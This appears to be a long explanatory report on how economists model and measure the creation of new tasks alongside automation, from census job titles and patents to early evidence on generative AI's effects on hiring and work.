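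In the simplified model, output per person grows only because people are more productive at newer tasks. This explains the third row of the table at the start, where people are 2% more productive at each task than at the one before it. After the oldest task is dropped and a new one is added, people are 2% more productive at every place in the sequence, so output rises by 2% whatever the value of σ.

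The model has a balanced growth path, on which output and wages grow at steady rates and the labour share stays constant. This requires that new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones (a reinstatement ratio, R, of 1) and that people save enough to build the machines. Wages then grow as fast as newer tasks raise people's productivity, and total output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of the workforce.

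If task creation and automation proceed at different rates, the labour share changes. When task creation is faster for long enough, people end up doing nearly all tasks and the labour share approaches 100%. When automation is faster and saving is low, there are too few machines to do all the tasks that machines could do, so people still do some of them and wages continue to grow. With higher saving, machines do a growing fraction of all tasks.

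Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy can bring the two rates back together. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, so firms have less reason to automate and more reason to develop tasks for people. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing everything in their model. A forecaster who sets R at 1 therefore assumes that AI will not make capital that cheap, and also that people will keep new tasks for some time before machines learn them.

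Task creation can raise or lower this economy's growth rate. Without it, automation produces growth by concentrating workers on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, if the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year, output per person grows by 2% a year, provided people save enough. With replacement at R = 1, that fraction stays constant and this source of growth disappears. By Trammell and Korinek's condition, replacement then raises growth only if people's productivity at the newest tasks rises by more than 2% a year. If it rises by 1%, the new tasks protect the labour share but halve the growth rate.

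Trammell and Korinek also note that a model in which new tasks replace old ones is nearly equivalent to one with a fixed list of tasks in which people become more productive every year. Either model would work for forecasting GDP alone, but the choice matters for forecasting jobs, because nearly all types of work are replaced over time in the first model and stay the same in the second.

### New procedures for the same tasks

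Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of broad tasks. Only the procedures for doing them change, and the firm picks whichever is cheapest. Inventing a procedure for a task therefore has the same effect on output as raising the productivity of labour or capital at that task. If the new procedure is worse than the existing ones, the firm doesn't use it and output stays the same. An invention therefore cannot lower output, although an extra required task can.

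In the example with ten tasks, doubling productivity at one of them raises output by 6% at σ = 0.5. Even if that task needed no workers, output would rise by only 23%, because the other nine still need them. At σ = 2, doubling productivity at one task raises output by 10%, the same as adding an eleventh task. When tasks are substitutes, then, it may be impossible to tell from output data whether a gain came from a better method or a new activity.

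This treatment fits tilling soil better than it fits work with no clear ancient equivalent. A forecaster would have to decide which ancient task a website designer performs, and the answer could be as broad as "communicating with customers". Jones and Tonetti also assume that once machines take over a task, it never returns to people. They think this is plausible over periods of a decade or more, and it simplifies the model. Because the list of tasks is also fixed, people can become better at the tasks they still do but can never gain one. R is therefore zero by construction, including in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, which use the same list.

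New varieties of goods can still enter Jones and Tonetti's growth accounts through a general productivity term, which covers everything that isn't specific to a task. They estimate that this term and the average improvement in people's productivity at their tasks have together contributed about −0.1% a year in the US private business sector since 1950. If new products and new ways for people to work had added a lot to measured output, this number would probably be well above zero.

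The figure is a sum, so it could include both a gain from new varieties and a loss from extra required tasks. It therefore doesn't prove that new products and new ways of working added nothing. It also has the weaknesses already noted in the dating of automation and in output statistics.

### Why firms would accept a task that lowers output

An obvious objection to the weak-link treatment is that no firm would adopt a task that lowers its own output, because it can carry on without the task. In Trammell and Korinek's equation, creating tasks is unproductive when σ is below 1, so growth continues through automation as if new tasks were impossible. On this view, the 17% loss would never occur, and the effect of a voluntary task on output would be zero or more.

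The reply is that required tasks often come with a new product. An airline cannot fly passengers without maintaining its aircraft and training its pilots. These tasks take labour away from other work, but the airline does them because people value the flights more than what they give up. The tasks are weak links in making the new product, and the gain comes from having that product at all.

A model in which new goods bring new tasks needs two layers. Tasks are complements within each good, and the goods are substitutes for one another, so consumers can benefit from a new good or ignore it. Jones and Tonetti explored a similar structure, in which new goods could require tasks that did not exist before. They found that it made their model much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions, and they left it for future research.

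Here is a small version, again an illustration that comes from none of the works cited. Suppose there are ten products, each needing ten tasks of its own. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between the tasks in a product and 2 between products. Workers are equally productive at every task and move to wherever they add most to output.

| What arrives | New tasks | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
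| An eleventh product that needs 10 tasks | 10 | +10% |
| An eleventh product that needs 20 tasks | 20 | +2.5% |
| One more required task in each existing product | 10 | −17% |

The product with 20 tasks takes four times as much labour per unit as one with ten, so the economy makes little of it and gains little from it. Adding it cannot lower output, though, because people can choose not to make it. The changes in the top and bottom rows each add ten tasks but have opposite effects. If the economy added the eleventh product and all 11 products then needed 11 tasks each, output would fall by 9%.

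Firms sometimes have to add a task to an existing product. A new law may require an audit, or criminals may find a new way to cheat online shops, which then have to screen their orders. The objection doesn't apply here, because a shop that refuses to screen loses more than the screening costs. The fall in output also isn't always a loss to society, since an audit may prevent harm that output statistics don't include.

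The two-layer model still assumes that products are substitutes, which is more accurate for some products than for others. Trammell and Korinek give factory-made and handmade goods as an example of close substitutes, since people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful. Food is a counterexample, since its share of spending fell as it became plentiful. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many tasks a new product brings and which existing goods it competes with.

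Counts of new occupations do not show how the new work affects output. Drone pilot and online fraud analyst each count as one new occupation, but the pilot's work is part of a new service, while much of the analyst's work is a new cost of selling existing goods.

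## Measuring how much new work past technology created

To account for new tasks, a forecaster needs to know how fast new work has appeared and how much of it appeared for each task that machines took over. Economists have measured the speed by counting new job titles and estimated the ratio from workers' share of income. The main studies of both kinds use US data, and neither method observes tasks directly.

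### Counting new job titles

The US census asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Coders match each answer to an index of about 30,000 job titles. If an answer fits none of them and keeps appearing, the coders report it, and managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add to the index. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Comparing each edition of the index with the one before gives a record of new work.

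Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, used such lists to find out which cities attract new jobs. A major difficulty was telling new jobs from old jobs with new names. In the 1991 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalogue of job duties, 310 titles looked new but had only been renamed or recoded. After removing them, Lin counted 830 new titles out of 12,741. A second, partly independent procedure gave only 89. For the 2000 census index, the two procedures nearly agreed, at 840 and 814. Lin was comparing cities, so the pattern of new titles mattered more than their total. Forecasters need the total, so the ninefold disagreement over the 1991 edition is a reason for them to use these counts with caution.

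Autor and colleagues extended the method to every census index from 1930 to 2018. They kept a job title only if it added a specialism, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement. They excluded "software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "software developer".

The index doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues, like Lin, therefore assume that the share of an occupation's workers who hold new titles equals the share of its titles that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5% of its workers count as doing new work. By this method, roughly 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added to the index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

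A job title can be new to the index without the work being entirely new, so the figure doesn't mean that six in ten workers do something nobody did in 1940. "Fingernail technician" was added in 2000 because a niche trade had grown, and "solar photovoltaic electrician" was added in 2018 because an old trade had gained a new speciality. Autor and colleagues say that new work is often of these two kinds. They give the Wright brothers as an exception. Both listed their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910.

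A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. A secretary in 2018 had the same title as one in 1940 but might have spent the day on spreadsheets and video calls. Counting new titles misses this kind of new work, and it overstates new work when an old job splits into specialities.

The index also adds titles late. Sommeliers served wine long before the index added their title in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared the timing of additions with how often job titles appeared in digitised books, and found that the typical new title entered the index in the decade of its peak use or the decade before. The Census Bureau also added few titles in 1990 and 2010, probably for administrative reasons. The most recent edition dates from 2018, so it cannot show any work that AI has created since 2022.

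### Who got the new work

Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations much as existing work was, with a large share in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, it shifted to the high and low ends of the pay scale. Among college-educated workers, new professional jobs fully offset the decline in new middle-paid work. Workers without a college education mostly got new jobs in low-paid personal and health services instead.

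In *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?*, Berger and Frey (2016) found a similar break in census job titles. New jobs in the 1970s favoured routine skills, but after 1980 they appeared mainly in occupations and industries that required abstract skills.

A forecaster can assume that new tasks will replace automated ones without assuming that the same people will do them. The total amount of work could stay the same while typists, for example, were left with worse job options.

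### Which inventions bring new work

To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The duties listed in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* describe what its workers do, and the job titles in the census index describe what the occupation produces. They represented words as points in space, with related words close together, so a patent could match an occupation without using the same words. For each decade, they kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that other patents cited often.

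A patent that resembles an occupation's duties counts as automation, because it may describe a machine that performs them. For mail handlers, one example is a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor. A patent that resembles the occupation's titles counts as augmentation, because it may improve or extend what the occupation offers. For beauty workers, one example is a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails. Augmentation here includes new products and services, so it is broader than helping someone get more done. A patent can count as both, and occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other.

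Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade. Once Autor and colleagues controlled for augmentation patents, automation patents had no clear relationship with new titles. They used lists of job titles to identify augmentation, which could make the result circular, but the result was similar when they removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents.

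This correlation could also arise if growing demand for an occupation's services attracted inventors and new specialists. To rule this out, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents before them and resemble those that follow. A breakthrough tends to lead to more patents in its field about 20 years later. Occupations linked to old breakthroughs therefore receive extra patents for reasons that have little to do with current demand. Using only this variation, they found that 10% more augmentation patents produced 2.0% to 3.0% more new titles over a decade, depending on the controls. Automation patents still had no clear effect.

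Over a decade, 10% more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36%, while 10% more automation patents lowered it by about 0.42%.

The balance between automation and augmentation also seems to have worsened for workers. Autor and colleagues report that automation reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980 than before, while augmentation did not raise it more strongly. The link between augmentation and new job titles also weakened. In their simpler estimates, 10% more augmentation patents went with 2.6% more new titles per decade before 1980 and 1.4% more afterwards. They caution that their measures of exposure to patents are too imprecise to be conclusive, since the same number of patents may represent different amounts of technical change in 1950 and 2000.

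These tests show where new work appears, but they are much less informative about its total amount, because they compare occupations within the same decade and remove anything that affects all of them equally. Suppose cheap software eliminated filing jobs and customers spent the savings on new kinds of therapy. Automation would then have created work, but the new job titles would appear among therapists rather than filing clerks, and the comparison would not attribute them to software.

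### New work from rising demand

New titles also appear without new technology. As the US population aged, spending shifted towards what older people buy. Autor and colleagues found that occupations that gained customers from this shift also gained new titles faster. The effect helps explain new titles among housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, while patents better explain those among electrical engineers and systems analysts. Falling demand can slow the creation of new titles. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new titles, and the same occupations had shown no such pattern in the two decades before.

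The clearest case comes from the Second World War, when the US government paid for large factories in places that had not been major manufacturing centres. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new jobs. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, against a national average share of about 7%. Nearly all of the extra new work was in jobs linked to technology, even though government orders had caused it.

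Past rates of new work partly reflect wars, ageing and rising incomes. If AI made people much richer, their spending could create new specialities faster than before, but fewer might appear if AI cut the incomes of most customers.

### Counting workers directly

The 60% figure rests on the assumption that new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues tested this using job descriptions that people wrote on census forms and a large annual survey. They matched each description to its closest title, which let them count the workers in new jobs instead of inferring the number.

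Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3% of workers had job titles added to the index since 1970. The older method, which assigns workers in proportion to titles, gives about one in three for the same period. This is too high by nearly a factor of two, probably because new titles start with few workers and gain them gradually. Lin had seen a hint of this in a 1971 survey, where most of the titles later added to the 1977 catalogue had almost no workers.

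The direct count may be somewhat low because Autor and colleagues required a closer match for new titles than for old ones and reclassified vague new titles, such as "aircraft worker", as existing work.

They also used an AI model to sort new job titles by whether technology had plausibly led to them. By this classification, only about a third of workers in new jobs, or 6% of all workers, had technology-linked titles. The rest had titles such as conference planner or drama therapist.

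New jobs pay about 16% more on average, mostly because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap is about 2%. A forecaster who weights work by pay should therefore use a slightly higher share than 18.3%. If the 16% gap applied throughout, new jobs would account for about 21% of wages.

### An arrival rate

These shares can be turned into an annual rate with one assumption, which is not in any of the papers. Suppose that every year a constant fraction r of all work moves into titles that are new that year, and that this work comes evenly from all older titles. After t years, the share of work still in the original titles is:

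share in old titles = e^(−r × t)

If 40% of work in 2018 was in job titles that existed in 1940, then new work arrives at a rate r of −ln(0.40)/78 = 0.0117, or about 1.2% a year. Dividing 60% by 78 years gives a lower figure, 0.8 percentage points a year, because it leaves out new titles that later lose workers to even newer ones.

| Evidence | Work in new titles | Arrival rate | Work in new titles after ten years at this rate |
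|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles, 1940–2018 | 60% | 1.2% a year | 11% |
| Share of titles, 1970–2018 | about 33% | 0.8% a year | 8% |
| Workers' own descriptions, 1970–2018 | 18.3% | 0.4% a year | 4% |
| Workers' own descriptions, 1930–1950 | 7.2% | 0.4% a year | 4% |

The middle two rows cover the same period and differ only in method. If the title method exaggerates the rate as much for the whole period since 1940 as it does for theirs, the true rate is about 0.6% a year, and 37% of work in 2018 was new since 1940. The method probably exaggerates less for older titles, because they have had more time to gain workers, so the true share may be between 37% and 60%.

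For a ten-year forecast, 0.4% is the better starting point and 1.2% is a high case. Titles created within those ten years would still be new, so they would have few workers, as in the direct count. The higher rates become more plausible over half a century.

The arrival rate measures new work but not lost work. The Census Bureau rarely removes a title from the index, because somebody may still report it, so lost work cannot be counted from titles. A count of titles therefore cannot give the reinstatement ratio (R), which depends on both.

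### Inferring new tasks from wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated both sides of the ratio without using job titles. They started from the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. It can grow because the economy produces more, because spending moves towards industries that pay out a larger share of their income in wages, or because labour's share rises within an industry. The last of these is the one that may indicate new tasks.

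Labour's share of an industry's income can change even if people and machines keep exactly the same tasks. When σ is below 1 and wages rise faster than the cost of machines, firms can't easily switch to machines, so a larger part of their income goes to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract this effect and treat what is left as a change in tasks:

change in task content = change in labour share − (1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × change in relative wages

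Here the change in labour share is proportional, and relative wages are wages compared with the cost of capital, adjusted for improvements in the productivity of labour and capital. The main estimates set σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at 0.8. Suppose labour receives 60% of an industry's income and relative wages rise by 10%. Labour's share should then rise by 0.2 × 0.4 × 10%, or 0.8%. If it falls by 3% instead, the change in task content is −3.8%.

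When this number is negative for an industry over a five-year period, Acemoglu and Restrepo count it as displacement, meaning that machines took over tasks, and when it is positive they count it as reinstatement, meaning that people gained new tasks. The first two columns of figures below add up the industries to show the annual effects of displacement and reinstatement on the economy's wage bill. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

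| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | R | Effect on wage bill without new tasks | Effect with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% a year | +0.47% a year | 1.0 | −17% | −0.4% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% a year | +0.35% a year | 0.5 | −19% | −10% |

For 40 years after World War II, people gained new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones. In the next 30 years, machines took over tasks faster and people gained new ones more slowly, until people were gaining tasks only half as fast as they lost them. The wage bill still grew in both periods because total output grew, but the last column shows only the effect of gaining and losing tasks.

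The ratio compares total wages, so it matches a ratio of task counts only if new tasks and automated tasks pay about the same. If new tasks pay better, as the evidence on job titles suggests, people gained fewer tasks than the ratio implies.

### How far to trust the ratio

The method records only the net change in each industry. Suppose that over five years the hospital industry automates work worth $5 million in wages and creates new work worth $2 million, while the software industry automates work worth $1 million and creates new work worth $3 million. The method would record $3 million of displacement in hospitals and $2 million of reinstatement in software, which gives an R of 0.67. The true totals are $6 million of displacement and $5 million of reinstatement, so the true R is 0.83.

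Netting subtracts the same amount from both rates, so it leaves a ratio of 1 unchanged and lowers a ratio below 1. If it subtracted 0.35% a year from each rate after 1987, the true rates would be 1.05% and 0.70%, and R would be 0.67 instead of 0.5. The net loss would still be 0.35% a year, so a forecaster can rely more on the difference between the two rates than on their ratio.

The other main weakness is that the change in task content is a residual, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the measured effects. If firms gained market power and raised prices, profits would rise, labour's share would fall, and the method would wrongly count the fall as automation. Moving work overseas could cause the same error. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against other data and found more displacement in industries with more robots and routine work, and more reinstatement in those with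 more new job titles. This makes their interpretation more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the residual comes from changes in tasks.

Autor and colleagues (2026) give a reason to prefer a task-based explanation. Labour's share of US income has fallen by about 10%, or 6 percentage points, since the early 2000s. If labour and capital are complements, as most economists think, ordinary substitution of machines for workers would not produce such a fall, but the loss of whole tasks to machines could. The size of the fall is not an independent check on the ratio, though, because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the ratio from labour shares.

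The reinstatement rates of 0.35% and 0.47% a year are close to the arrival rate of 0.4% from the direct count of workers. This is probably a coincidence, because the two methods measure different things. An electrician who specialises in solar panels adds to the count of new jobs, but labour's share needn't change. A nurse who takes on new duties without a new title may raise labour's share and never appear in the count.

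### What earlier forecasters would have predicted

Machines took over most farm work in the United States during the 20th century, and the share of workers on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000. Someone in 1900 who listed every task in the American economy and correctly foresaw which ones machines would take over might still have expected mass unemployment or a much shorter working life if they assumed no new tasks would appear.

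The forecaster would also have underestimated growth. Suppose that 2 workers in every 100 could now feed everyone as well as 40 had before, that the other 38 joined the 60 who already worked elsewhere, and that nothing else improved. Output outside farming would have risen by 63%, which is 0.5% a year over a century. Income per person actually grew by about 2% a year, or roughly sevenfold over the century. A forecaster who foresaw farm machinery perfectly would therefore have predicted at most a quarter of the actual growth rate.

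The example shows that machines can take over a very large part of the base-year list while employment and growth hold up, but not that new tasks were the reason. Many people who left farms took existing jobs as teachers, clerks and factory workers. Steady growth also fits Jones and Tonetti's model, which has no new tasks.

Job titles give a better test from 1940 onwards. The United States had about 48 million workers in 1940 and 156 million in 2018. If 60% of the 2018 jobs had titles that did not exist in 1940, a forecaster who correctly predicted employment in every 1940 title would have expected 62 million jobs in 2018 and missed 94 million. With the lower estimate of 37%, the forecaster would have missed 58 million. Some of these errors would be harmless, since a forecast that included electricians in general would have covered those who now install solar panels. Even so, the old titles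 alone had more workers in 2018 than the whole economy had in 1940, so new work did more than replace jobs lost to automation.

A fixed list can still help predict which workers will lose tasks. Autor and colleagues cite research on the telephone company AT&T, which introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. In each city, the number of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. Someone who had marked the operator's job as automatable would have been right, regardless of what new work appeared elsewhere.

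The reinstatement ratio (R) is less reliable for forecasting. A forecaster in 1987 who knew how much automation was coming, and assumed that R would stay at 1 as it had for 40 years, would have predicted that changes in tasks would have no net effect on the wage bill over the next 30 years. Another forecaster who knew the same but used a fixed list of tasks, with R at zero, would have predicted a loss of 19%. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss was 10%, so the two forecasts would have been wrong by about the same amount in opposite directions.

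### If automation is much faster

The arrival rate of new tasks and R, the ratio of new tasks people gain to tasks automated, give similar forecasts only while automation proceeds at roughly its past speed. Suppose AI takes over 40 of 100 tasks in five years. If R is 0.5, people gain 20 new tasks. If new tasks arrive at 1.2% a year and people do all of them, they gain only about six, and R is 0.15. At 0.4% a year, they gain about two, and R is 0.05.

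An arrival rate assumes that new work takes time to develop, however many people need it, because firms have to invent the product, find customers and train staff. A fixed ratio assumes that automation itself speeds up the creation of new work, for example by making workers cheaper to hire or customers richer. Evidence from demand shocks gives the fixed ratio some support, since new jobs multiplied within a decade where the government built wartime plants. But the gain there was about a third of a percentage point of employment, far less than the 20 tasks in the example would require.

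The patent evidence also counts against a fixed ratio, because occupations with more automation did not gain more new titles. This evidence isn't decisive, since the new work could have appeared in other occupations. A forecaster of fast automation should probably use the arrival rate as the main case and treat R = 0.5 as optimistic for workers. No period in these data had automation fast enough to test either assumption.

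## What new work AI has created so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have close to four years of data on how generative AI, which produces text and images, has changed work.

Several changes would be signs that AI is creating new tasks. Employers might hire for jobs that did not exist before, such as AI compliance specialist. People might take on new tasks in their existing jobs. AI might make it worthwhile to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Firms might also need more workers after adopting AI, but this sign is ambiguous because a firm whose costs fall may sell more and hire people for the same tasks as before.

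### New job titles

The latest edition of the census index of job titles predates ChatGPT, so researchers can't yet use it to identify new work created by recent AI. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that new AI-specific roles have appeared in China and on online job markets, and that demand for writing and translation has fallen by 20% to 50%. These findings aren't enough to determine which change is larger, because the first is a list of new roles and the second is a fall in demand for two services.

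Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross who also runs a responsible AI consultancy, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as AI data labeller, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023.

The answers imply that AI has created two jobs for each one it has destroyed, but the 6% figure for new jobs is hard to believe. Over three and a half years, it implies that work moves into new jobs at about 1.7% a year, even though it should include only jobs created by AI. That is more than four times the 0.4% a year that Autor and colleagues found for earlier technologies by counting workers directly. Some people probably counted an old job that now involves AI. The two groups contain only about 75 and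 38 people, so a few dozen inaccurate answers would change the ratio greatly.

The 3% may also be wrong. Someone a firm decided not to hire hasn't lost a job, and if YouGov polled only employed people, it missed anyone who lost a job and is still looking for another.

New kinds of work may appear sooner in freelance markets, because clients write a new description for each project. A November 2026 report in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series, produced with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects combined skills in new ways and had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if clients believe AI creates work. Larger projects are also weak evidence of more work overall, since clients may be combining several small jobs into one.

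Much of the change in work may be happening inside jobs that keep their titles. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses job adverts to examine how exposed advertised work is to AI. It attributes a large share of the change in that exposure to new task content in jobs that firms were still advertising.

### New tasks in existing jobs

The best evidence on such changes comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

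Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot or offered training. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new work because of AI. Among teachers in this group, one in ten reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

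About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, for example prompting a chatbot for marketing copy and refining the results. Another 35% involved checking what AI produced or making sure people used it properly. Most of the rest involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing a law firm's policy on chatbots.

Some of these tasks may not last. Humlum and Vestergaard think the large amount of integration work probably reflects an early phase in which firms are still setting up the tools. Other tasks deal with problems AI causes rather than adding benefits. Checking homework for AI-written text is new work for teachers, for example, but it doesn't help pupils learn more than they did before chatbots existed.

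The percentages are also shares of people, but a forecaster needs to know how much working time goes to new tasks. ChatGPT had been out for two years at the time of the survey, so to match the historical rate of 0.4% a year, new tasks would have to take up about 0.8% of all working time. If 17% of workers had such tasks, each would need to spend nearly 5% of their time on them, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. That is plausible for users at workplaces that promoted AI, but less plausible for the whole economy, because the survey covered some of the most exposed occupations and many people in them did not use chatbots.

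### Tasks from other occupations

AI may also help people do work that used to belong to someone else's job. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI economists in July, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. A marketing manager might ask for help with computer code, for example. Most work messages were too general to be linked to any occupation. Of those that could be linked to one, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's.

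These figures don't show that the work was new to the person. The marketing manager, for example, may have been editing the company's website for years. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) notes the researchers' caution that the data could not separate new activities from existing duties.

OpenAI's follow-up in September 2026 looked at whether people kept such tasks. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) argues that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same if these activities become regular responsibilities. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages that US users sent between April and July 2026, and identified each user's occupation from what they entered when they signed up for a business account. They then followed about 6,200 workers from month to month. The Chinese news agency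 财联社, in *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of workers' AI activity spent on cross-occupation tasks they had tried before, April | 13.1% |
| The same share, July | 25.9% |
| Chance of using AI for a cross-occupation task next month, after using it for that task this month | 23.6% |
| The same chance for similar workers who had not used it for that task this month | 8.4% |

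Some of the rise from 13.1% to 25.9% is built into the measure. A task counts if the worker has tried it before, and the list of tasks a person has tried can only grow, so the share would tend to rise even if nobody's habits changed. The share grew by 7.4 percentage points in May but by only 1.9 in July.

The comparison between 23.6% and 8.4% is more convincing because it suggests that some tasks become habits. Even so, in more than three out of four cases, the worker did not use AI for the same task the next month.

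In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat logs with a nationally representative US survey and found that measures based on logs tend to sort too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. This could make OpenAI's 43.5% too high or too low, depending on which chats are misclassified.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to businesses, so it benefits from the idea that AI broadens jobs. But the main problem for forecasters is that a task can be new to a worker without being new to the economy. If a marketing manager uses ChatGPT to write code that a programmer would otherwise have written, the economy has gained no task, and the programmer may have lost some work. The OpenAI reports are good evidence that tasks are not confined to particular occupations, but they provide little evidence about the reinstatement ratio (R).

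### Work that nobody would have done

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked the company's staff what percentage of the work they currently did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, meaning that "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". The average answer was 27%.

Respondents chose from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, with 0–20% the lowest. Anyone who thought Claude had added nothing therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it had added 15%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the average, the true figure could be from 17% to 37%, even if everyone judged their own work perfectly.

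Much of this extra work is probably more of the same tasks. For example, an engineer might build a data dashboard that was never worth a week of anyone's time before, but building dashboards is an old task. Claude also does part of the work, so the 27% doesn't measure new tasks for people. The figure may also be higher than it would be elsewhere, because these employees work for the company that makes Claude. They know Claude unusually well, their employer benefits from a high figure, and AI companies have many experiments that their staff would like to run.

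The figure is still useful as a rough upper limit. Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply that people and firms used AI for about 1.4% of all task instances in mid-2026. If 27% of that work would not have happened without AI, the extra work comes to about 0.4% of the total. That is roughly 0.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, even if everyone uses AI as inventively as Anthropic's staff.

### Hiring after firms adopt AI

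*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the widest study of firms adopting generative AI, covering 41 countries with 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records. It counts a company as an adopter if the company advertised jobs that involved using generative AI.

A company may adopt AI because it is already growing, in which case its later hiring is weak evidence of AI's effect. To reduce this problem, the study compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. A head office's decision to use AI is less likely to depend on how business is going at one affiliate abroad.

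Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that affiliates of adopting companies shifted towards senior staff. Senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. The junior share of staff fell by 1.9 percentage points, mainly because firms had more senior workers. The evidence that total employment grew was only suggestive.

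Their model splits the change in demand for each group of workers into two parts:

change in demand for a group ≈ productivity effect for the whole firm + change in the group's task content

The productivity effect is the same for all workers. AI lowers the firm's costs, so the firm sells more and needs more staff of every kind. The change in task content differs by group, and is positive if the group gains tasks and negative if it loses them. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found suggestive evidence of a modest productivity gain. If, for illustration, that gain raised demand for all staff by 2%, senior workers' task content would have risen by about 4.7% and junior workers' would have fallen by about 5%.

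Not all of the senior workers' gain would be new work. A senior lawyer might now use AI to draft what a trainee used to draft, which only moves an existing task from one person to another. The method also measures only the net change for each group, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's does for each industry. It is a more reliable measure of who gained from AI at these firms than of how many new tasks there were.

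Two Danish studies are less encouraging. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers who encouraged chatbot use did not hire or pay differently from those who didn't. Chatbot users' earnings and hours also stayed in line with those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of users with new AI-related tasks. Users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and those who did had faster wage growth, but they were too few to raise the average.

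Their data end in December 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its earlier employment trend. Relative to non-adopters, these firms' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. They hired fewer people rather than laying staff off. Employment in AI-exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

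The studies probably disagree partly because one uses later data, and the gap was still widening in 2025. They also define adoption differently, one using workers' reports about chatbots and the other an official survey of firms' use of AI in general.

The central bank's result may also be compatible with the one from 41 countries. All of the Danish shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied affiliates of multinationals. Large firms may be better able to turn lower costs into extra sales, or to find other work for their staff. If so, a forecaster who generalises from large companies will overestimate how much labour demand AI creates.

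### Young workers in exposed jobs

Much of the strongest evidence of substitution concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed US payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

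The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, not a fall in employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a 19% fall in the first group relative to the second. If young people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they would widen the gap by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second.

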